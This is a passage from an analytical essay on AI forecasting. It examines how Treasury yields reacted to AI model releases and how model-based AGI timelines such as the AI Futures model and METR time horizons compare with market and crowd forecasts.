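Each implied change is small, but over 30 releases they would lower expected growth by 1.47 points, which is most of the roughly 2% a year that advanced economies normally achieve. The other reading, that the annual probability of an extreme outcome fell by 2.93 points, is no easier to believe, because investors must have started with a probability at least that high. In Chow and colleagues' model, Cotra's timeline corresponds to about 3.3% a year. Investors would have had to hold a timeline nearly as short as hers at the end of 2022 and then almost abandon it by the end of 2025, while AI was improving faster than nearly everyone had forecast. News between releases could have offset part of these changes, but Andrews and Farboodi accept that the estimates may seem surprisingly large and that the model's assumptions are implausible.

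The total seems even stranger given conservation of expected evidence. Investors know that laboratories release new models several times a year. If they expected yields to fall each time, they would buy bonds beforehand, and yields would fall before the window opened. A series of falls within the window therefore means that the releases repeatedly surprised investors in the same direction, that investors were slow to learn, or that chance played a large part.

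### Who gains from AI

Yields could also fall for other reasons, even if investors expect more growth. In Maresca's second model, for example, people whose incomes AI threatens pay more for safe bonds. Farboodi mentioned a related possibility in comments published by MIT Sloan, noting that people expect AI to disrupt the labour market.

Andrews and Farboodi also discuss a savings-glut explanation from the economist Ricardo Caballero. Rich households save a larger share of their income and wealth than poor ones. If good AI news makes the rich richer, total saving rises, some of the extra money goes into safe bonds, and interest rates fall. Lower rates then help keep the prices of AI companies high. Unlike Maresca's explanation, this one doesn't require anyone to become poorer.

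The weak reaction of Nvidia and the S&P 500 is some evidence against a savings glut, which should begin with a rise in share prices. However, investors may have gained from companies that aren't yet publicly traded, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Christensen and Rudebusch add that data on saving rates don't support any of the proposed explanations.

### Safer government debt

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Lustig, Kung and Paron, April 2026) proposes that good AI news makes the government a safer borrower. Faster growth raises tax revenue more than it raises spending. People who earn more move into higher tax brackets, but Medicare spending depends mainly on the number of people over 65, and pensions already being paid rise with prices, not wages.

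Lustig, Kung and Paron start from rules of thumb published by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). If productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue and saves only $43 billion on mandatory programmes such as Social Security. Faster growth has the opposite effect. The three calculate that an extra 0.1 points of annual growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the government's debt, which is worth about $32 trillion, and would lower Treasury yields by about 0.7 points if investors fully priced it in. An extra half point of annual growth would keep the debt near 124% of GDP in 2055, compared with 172% in the CBO's projection.

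In the first version of the event study, which covered 17 releases, ten-year yields fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days. By this arithmetic, investors would have had to raise their growth forecasts by only about 0.01 points per release to produce that fall. That is a much smaller revision than the household model requires, and an upward revision is what one would expect after good news.

The calculation is fragile, though. The post gives the fall in yields as 0.7 points in one place and 1.01 in another. It also says that tax revenue grows 1.07 times as fast as the economy, but that the argument depends on a figure of 1.53. The projected budgets for the next thirty years have a combined value of minus $12.5 trillion, so the debt has value only because investors expect large surpluses after 2055. KfW (2026), the German development bank, notes that the CBO's baseline already includes 0.1 points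 of extra annual growth from AI, so an investor who shares that baseline would have to expect even more growth from AI before she considered the debt safer.

The government might also not keep the money. Lustig, Kung and Paron point out that Congress used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years by cutting taxes. The Brookings working paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* warns that AI could also raise spending on the old by lengthening lives, create a need for income support for displaced workers, and lower average tax rates if income moves from labour to capital. Bove (2026) reports an estimate that AI could cut the deficit by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but that its side effects could cancel more than half of this.

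If "faster" releases made US government debt safer, insurance against a default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found that its price mostly moved as it did around random dates. This test isn't decisive, because Lustig, Kung and Paron expect most of the fall in yields to come from lower expected inflation and a smaller reward for holding long-term bonds, and the price of default insurance reflects neither directly.

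Yields on inflation-linked bonds (TIPS) fell too, which lower inflation can't explain. In Christensen and Rudebusch's three-day windows, the TIPS yield for the period five to ten years ahead fell by a total of about 0.63 percentage points, while their estimates of the short-term rates that investors expected in that period fell by only 0.28 on average. Part of the difference may reflect a smaller risk premium, which fits the fiscal explanation, although the 0.63-point fall was not statistically significant.

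### Open-weight models

All the models in the main sample are closed, meaning only the company that built each one can run or modify it freely. Companies such as Meta and DeepSeek instead publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download the models and adapt them. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, compared 24 closed releases with 23 open-weight ones, using windows of 15 trading days on either side of each release.

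Thirty-year Treasury yields fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points around releases of open-weight models. The difference was highly significant, but in some tests the rise around open-weight releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields. When Björkegren combined all 47 releases, the average effect was close to zero. If open-weight releases count as AI news as much as closed ones do, the large cumulative fall in expected growth mostly disappears.

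The comparison also casts doubt on the split by Metaculus forecasts. In this larger sample, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the AGI date earlier and those that moved it later. He also found no clear difference by the models' performance or, for open-weight models, by country of origin. Andrews and Farboodi later added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, and yields still fell around "faster" releases, though the result was less statistically significant. The two studies use different dates and laboratories, and each has so few events that both patterns could change as more models come out.

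If the opposite reactions are real, investors may care more about who controls a new model than about how capable it is. Björkegren suggests that open-weight models let many ordinary firms invest in AI, and that these firms would have to borrow, whereas large technology companies can pay for much of their investment themselves. More borrowing would raise yields. *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026) describes a similar effect from data centres, whose builders sell long-term bonds that investors have to absorb. Open-weight models might also spread the gains from AI more widely. In an economic model like Maresca's, that would leave fewer people afraid of becoming poor and so reduce the demand for safe bonds.

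### Why the reaction does not give a date

The falls in yields around "faster" releases are good evidence that bond investors respond to AI news. To infer how the news changed their timelines, a forecaster has to choose among explanations that differ even on whether investors now expect more growth or less. Suppose she gives a 20% chance that a release made investors expect transformative AI sooner, and thinks yields had a 60% chance of falling if it did and a 50% chance if it didn't. Seeing yields fall would raise her estimate only from 20% to 23%.

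Even with the right explanation for a move in yields, a forecaster couldn't derive a date for transformative AI, because an event study measures only changes. If she knew that a release had raised investors' yearly probability of transformative AI by 0.1 percentage points, that probability could have risen from 0.2% to 0.3% or from 5% to 5.1%. To find out which, she would have to look at the level of interest rates and guess what it would be without AI.

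The study also cannot confirm the Metaculus date, because it uses that date to classify which releases were good news. The correlation between bond yields and the Metaculus date suggests that bond investors and Metaculus users reacted to some of the same information, but they could have done so even if their timelines were decades apart.

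## Checking model-based timelines against market and crowd forecasts

Unlike bond yields, a model can give a date for transformative AI. A model-based forecast also lists its assumptions, so anyone can change one and see how far the date moves. Many of those assumptions are guesses, and comparing the forecast with one from a market or a crowd may show whether they are reasonable. The comparison helps only if both forecasts are about the same event under the same conditions, and it helps less if they rely on the same evidence.

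### Extrapolating time horizons

The simplest current models extend METR's time horizons. In May 2026 the 80% time horizon of the best model METR had tested was about 3.1 hours. To get a date from this, a forecaster chooses how fast the horizon will double and how long a horizon AI needs for a given job, such as all the programming at an AI company. If the horizon doubles every four months and the job needs a working year, about 2,000 hours, then 9.3 doublings remain. They would take 37 months, until June 2029. Other choices give other years:

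| Horizon required | Doubles every 7 months | Doubles every 4 months | First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |
| One working year | 2031 | 2029 | 2028 |
| 100 working years | 2035 | 2031 | 2029 |

The last column shows superexponential growth. The doubling time shrinks so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the required horizon affects the date much less. The argument for it is that AI should eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, which steady doubling never quite achieves.

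### The AI Futures model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from the same extrapolation and adds factors that could change the trend. Growth in computing power and research staff may slow, while AI systems may speed up the research that improves them. The model has three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, which could replace a leading AI company's entire programming staff. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best human at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill the project calls research taste. In the third, AI improves itself until it equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then surpasses them.

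The AI Futures forecasters, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, each enter their own estimates into the model and then adjust its output by judgement. In December 2025, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder using Lifland's estimates. He moved it to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. An "AI Futures date" can therefore be either the model's output or a person's adjusted forecast.

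Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two alternatives to time horizons in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. A simplified version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so an automated coder would arrive in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the project derived from surveys of Anthropic's employees, the date would be November 2027. If current uplift were only 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, a five-month doubling time would give spring 2030.

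### The most sensitive assumptions

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the AI Futures model has 33 parameters. One of them, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, could by itself move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note, thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to estimate that parameter precisely.

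Kwa's alternative model has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. It assumes that people do whatever AI can't, so automating a fraction *f* of research tasks makes research labour 1/(1 − *f*) times as productive. Automating half the tasks doubles productivity, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The automated fraction rises along an S-shaped curve as computing power and software improve. The median date for 99% automation is 2032. The most important assumptions are how quickly better AI leads to more automation and how quickly further software improvements become harder to find. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and calls its inputs educated guesses.

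Cotra's biological anchors, an older model that gave a median of 2050 for transformative AI, shows how much one wrong input can distort a forecast. A retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* finds that the model was close on spending and the price of computation, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. Over ten years, algorithms become 14 times as efficient at the first rate and 59,000 times as efficient at the second. Cotra's view has since changed a lot. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

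### The latest dates

The medians from AI Futures have moved by years within twelve months:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

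The April change followed faster growth in time horizons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) also reports that Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The November change came mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the central result that, since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

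In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. When they kept only the model runs that matched this speed-up, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Also requiring the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May made the dates later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

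Keeping only the matching runs is a form of Bayesian updating, but evidence this improbable suggests that the model may leave something out. Lifland and colleagues looked for a missing factor but reached no strong conclusion.

The evidence is also hard to check. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of what its researchers had found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

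### Matching the event and the conditions

In July 2026 the Metaculus median for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. In November the AI Futures forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. These forecasts are about five years apart, but they aren't directly comparable, because the first predates METR's assessment and they concern different events. In the discussion under the forum copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reply to a reader confirmed that the AI Futures milestone includes designing a complex machine with hundreds of parts. That would cover designing a car, but a system could meet the milestone without being able to assemble the model car that the Metaculus question requires.

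Model-based and market forecasts also assume different conditions. Since August, the AI Futures forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as technically feasible, while traders have to allow for pauses and regulation. These were serious possibilities in 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

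Suppose a model gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nobody slows AI development. A trader accepts that figure, but sees a 40% chance of a slowdown that would cut the chance of AGI by then to 10%. Her forecast is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%. A market price of 34 cents would therefore be fully consistent with the model's 50%, which assumes no slowdown.

An exchange could match a model's assumption of no slowdown by offering a conditional contract, which refunds everyone if a slowdown happens. The contract's price could still differ from the model's forecast, because alarming progress makes a slowdown more likely. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. Without a slowdown, AGI arrives by 2028 with a probability of 80% if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow, so a model that assumes no slowdown gives 45%. But if the chance of a slowdown is 60% when progress is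 fast and only 10% when it is slow, the absence of a slowdown is evidence of slow progress. Fast progress accounts for only 31% of the cases in which the contract isn't refunded, so a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2028 has a fair price of about 32 cents.

Medians can also hide agreement or disagreement. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set *AI 2027* in the year they considered most likely for AGI, but their medians were later. In December 2025 Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Someone certain that it would arrive between 2030 and 2035 could share his median and still disagree with him about the probabilities for both 2027 and 2050. Comparing probabilities for several fixed years is safer.

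If a gap remains after all this, one side may know something the other doesn't. Modellers may have studied AI research more closely than most traders, and Kokotajlo says private information influenced his December forecast. Traders may know more about politics, or may have read the resolution criteria more carefully. Sometimes the missing information is public. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks before METR's assessment surprised so many people, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

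### Combining two forecasts

Suppose a model gives a probability of 50% and a market gives 20% for the same event under the same conditions. One common way to combine them is to take the geometric mean of their odds. The model's odds are 1 and the market's are 1/4, so the combined odds are √(1 × 1/4) = 1/2, a probability of 33%.

Another rule treats the two forecasts as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose both sides started from a prior of 10%, or odds of 1/9. The model's evidence then multiplied those odds by 9 and the market's multiplied them by 2.25. Applying both gives

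1/9 × 9 × 2.25 = 2.25

or 69%. The result is higher than either forecast because each side found reasons to raise the prior that the other had not seen.

Traders who have read the model make this calculation wrong, because the market's 20% already includes some of the model's evidence. To avoid counting it twice, one should multiply the market's odds only by the part of the factor of 9 that traders haven't used. If they have used half of it (a factor of 3, since 3 × 3 = 9), the combined odds are 1/4 × 3 = 3/4:

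| Share of the model's evidence already in the price | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Half | 43% |
| Two thirds | 34% |
| All | 20% |

In the bottom row, the traders accepted all the model's evidence and still arrived at 20%, so they must have had other evidence that cut the odds by a factor of four. In that case, the market price is already the combined forecast. With these figures, the geometric mean gives about the same answer as assuming that traders have used two thirds of the model's evidence. Two thirds seems a reasonable guess for a well-known model, but nobody has measured the share.

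The same problem arises when several models agree. In August, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because uplift, revenue and time horizons had all given nearly the same date for the automated coder. But the three methods share most of their model, and all measure the progress of the same few AI systems. AI Futures Project acknowledges that the forecasters may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views, and that Lifland saw some results before he set his uplift estimates. Sarma and colleagues similarly treat the shift towards earlier dates in surveys, markets and models as a stronger signal because they describe the three methods as independent. But the people behind all three watched the same releases, so the shift deserves less weight than three independent findings would.

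### Testing with indicator questions

Indicator questions can show sooner whether to trust the model or the crowd. Suppose the model gives 60% to some event next year and the crowd gives it 20%. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio is 60/20 = 3 in the model's favour, and a reader who gave the two equal weight should now give the model 75%. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is 40/80 = 0.5, and the model's weight falls to 33%.

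Model-based timelines can be checked against market or crowd forecasts only when both cover the same question and are made before the outcome is known. The AI Futures Project made such comparisons possible in January 2026 by inviting the public to forecast that year's benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion. Forecasts of time horizons could also be compared. The 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the LEAP survey opened in April 2026. If it doubled every four months, it would reach about six hours by the end of December, whereas the median expert expected 3.4 hours.

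A forecaster can gain credibility from a result she thought unlikely if others thought it even less likely. Kokotajlo's model gave a probability under 4% to the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's assessment. If a crowd had given it 1%, the likelihood ratio could have been almost 4 in the model's favour. No crowd seems to have published such a forecast, so the real ratio is unknown. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher to whom Kokotajlo partly defers on uplift, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to Zvi.

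Some indicators become unusable when they matter most. Kokotajlo worried in 2025 that METR would have practically given up measuring time horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost far more to build and to test on people. Forecasters might then be unable to tell steady growth from superexponential growth.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* describes month by month how AI might automate its own development. Its forecasters grade it by estimating how fast each measure has advanced relative to the scenario, so 50% means half as fast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace:

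| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Two versions, one containing a graphing error | 104% of the pace of the correct version, 66% of the other |
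| Speed-up of AI research | | Behind, mostly because the forecasters lowered their estimate of the starting point |

Averaging by category gives a total of 58–66%, while the 15 predictions taken individually have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project prefers the lower figures because seven of the 15 concern computing power. In August 2026 it regraded the scenario at 70–90% and used 75%, which would put the automated coder in mid-2027.

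The scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts, so a score of 65% isn't necessarily a failure. The scenario has a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Lifland's median at the time was 2030, at least 57 months after publication, which corresponds to at most 40% of the scenario's pace. By that measure, progress in 2025 was faster than he expected. Kokotajlo's median was closer to the scenario. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that Kokotajlo's median roughly matched the scenario when the team began writing and had moved somewhat later by publication.

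The grade alone also can't show whether the scenario beat a rival forecast. Suppose a believer expected a pace of 100%, with a standard deviation of 30 points, and a sceptic expected 40%, with a standard deviation of 20. If both distributions are normal, a result of 65% is about 1.4 times as likely under the sceptic's forecast as under the believer's, while a result of 75% is about 2.2 times as likely under the believer's. The two ways of averaging the same 15 predictions would therefore favour different forecasts.

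The AI-driven speed-up of AI research was behind the scenario in February and August, when it was one of the worst results. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's estimate put it five months ahead. Uncertainty about the measure explains this reversal more easily than three months of extraordinary progress, though both may have contributed.

### Public bets on timelines

A public bet also tests a forecast, and shows that someone is prepared to lose money on it. If a believer stakes $1,000 against a sceptic's $4,000 that AGI will arrive by 2030, her bet implies a probability of at least 20%, and his at most 20%. The bet doesn't show whether her probability is 25% or 90%, and it tests only the claim as they agreed to word it.

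*2025 in AI predictions* lists an offer by the programmer Victor Taelin to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could, which is much narrower than most definitions. The list marks the prediction false. If Taelin gave it 60% and a sceptic gave it 5%, the failure favours the sceptic by a likelihood ratio of 95/40, or about 2.4. A large stake doesn't increase that ratio, although it suggests that the 60% was sincere.

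People who offer such bets are also unusually confident, so their losses are weak evidence about more cautious forecasters who expect AGI soon. Predictions published by both sides are more useful. *My AI Predictions for 2027* responds to the scenario by forecasting that AI will still not be meaningfully self-improving at the end of 2027. Suppose this sceptical forecast gives a superhuman AI researcher a 5% chance by then and the AI Futures forecast gives it 60%. If one arrives by then, the evidence would favour the AI Futures forecast by 12 to 1. If none does, it would favour the sceptical forecast by 2.4 to 1. A deliberate slowdown would invalidate the test, because the AI Futures forecast assumes there won't be one.

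### Linking an indicator to a distant event

Passing an indicator test matters only if it changes the probability of the distant event, and forecasters may disagree about by how much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But it notes that someone can also have a long timeline because they think benchmarks measure progress poorly, and it describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize.

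Conditional questions bring such differences into the open. Suppose a believer and a sceptic both give AI an 80% chance of passing a certain test by 2028. They answer two further questions about AGI by 2035:

| | If AI passes | If AI fails | Forecast today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 70% | 10% | 58% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 10% | 18% |

If AI passes, the gap between them grows from 40 to 50 percentage points. They predicted the result equally well, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The answers in the table show in advance that a bet on the test would have been pointless.

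Conditional questions also let a reader combine parts of forecasts from different sources. Suppose a crowd thinks an indicator event is 30% likely, and that AGI by 2035 is 50% likely if the event happens and 15% likely if it doesn't. Its overall forecast is then 25.5%. A reader who trusts a model more on near-term progress might replace the 30% with the model's 60% but keep the crowd's conditional forecasts, which gives 36%. Those conditional forecasts are the weak point, because nobody can score them until 2035.

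### When crowds and models copy each other

If Metaculus users repeat a famous model's date, their agreement adds no evidence for that date. Modelers also draw on other people's views. The AI Futures Project cites an aggregate of Metaculus and Manifold forecasts when it compares methods, and Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time for uplift than the survey data suggested, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt.

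Forecasters may copy a model they have read, which is a good reason to discount their agreement with it, but if they still disagree, they may have found a mistake. Organisers could measure the copying by collecting forecasts just before and after a model appears, or by asking people to forecast before they read it. They could also ask about indicators the modellers haven't published figures for. These methods wouldn't remove the influence of evidence that everyone has seen, such as METR's time horizons.

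### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast that AGI is close may attract investment and speed up AI development, or frighten governments into slowing it down. Sarma and colleagues call this problem reflexivity and list it among the limits of current methods. The AI Futures forecasters clearly hope for the second effect, since their November update calls for an industry-wide pause. Publishing the evidence behind a forecast might also affect the outcome. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions partly by arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster.

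Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 without a pause and no chance with one. Suppose also that the probability of a pause equals the probability of AGI that forecasters publish. If they publish 60%, the true chance of AGI falls to 60% × 40% = 24%. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is 37.5%, because 60% × 62.5% = 37.5%.

AI Futures assumes no slowdown, which avoids this circularity but makes the forecast harder to test. If governments impose a pause in 2027 and no superhuman researcher appears, the forecasters can say their condition wasn't met. To keep the forecast testable, they would have to specify in advance what counts as a substantial slowdown and publish indicators that resolve before such a slowdown is likely.

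### Right about benchmarks, wrong about transformation

A timeline model could predict benchmark results correctly while overestimating what AI does in practice. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares time-horizon estimates with data on real work inside two AI companies. At OpenAI, AI systems completed 80% of tasks that take people about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks. At Google, they completed 80% of tasks that take people about nine minutes. Benchmark scores implied horizons 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google figure.

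Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. A constant gap also matters less than it seems, since AI that doubles its horizon every four months would make up a factor of 33 in 20 months. Naam's more serious claim is that the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Going from 16 minutes to a working year requires about 13 doublings, which would take a little over four years at four months per doubling but 13 years at one year per doubling.

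These figures are stronger evidence against dates based on time horizons than against those based on uplift, because AI can speed up research by doing many short tasks. But measured uplift can also overstate how much faster AI is improving. In METR's assessment, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, while the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. That improvement is measured mostly on tasks with clear answers.

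A forecaster who knows when AI research will be automated must still estimate whether and when transformative AI will follow. Suppose she accepts a model's 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by 2028. If it arrives by that date, she puts the chance that world output will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2040 at 30%; if it doesn't, she puts it at 5%. Her overall forecast for such growth is therefore 17.5%. The arrival of the AI researcher by 2028 would raise it to only 30%. To go higher, she needs evidence from outside the AI laboratories, such as how quickly hospitals, builders and manufacturers raise their output with AI.
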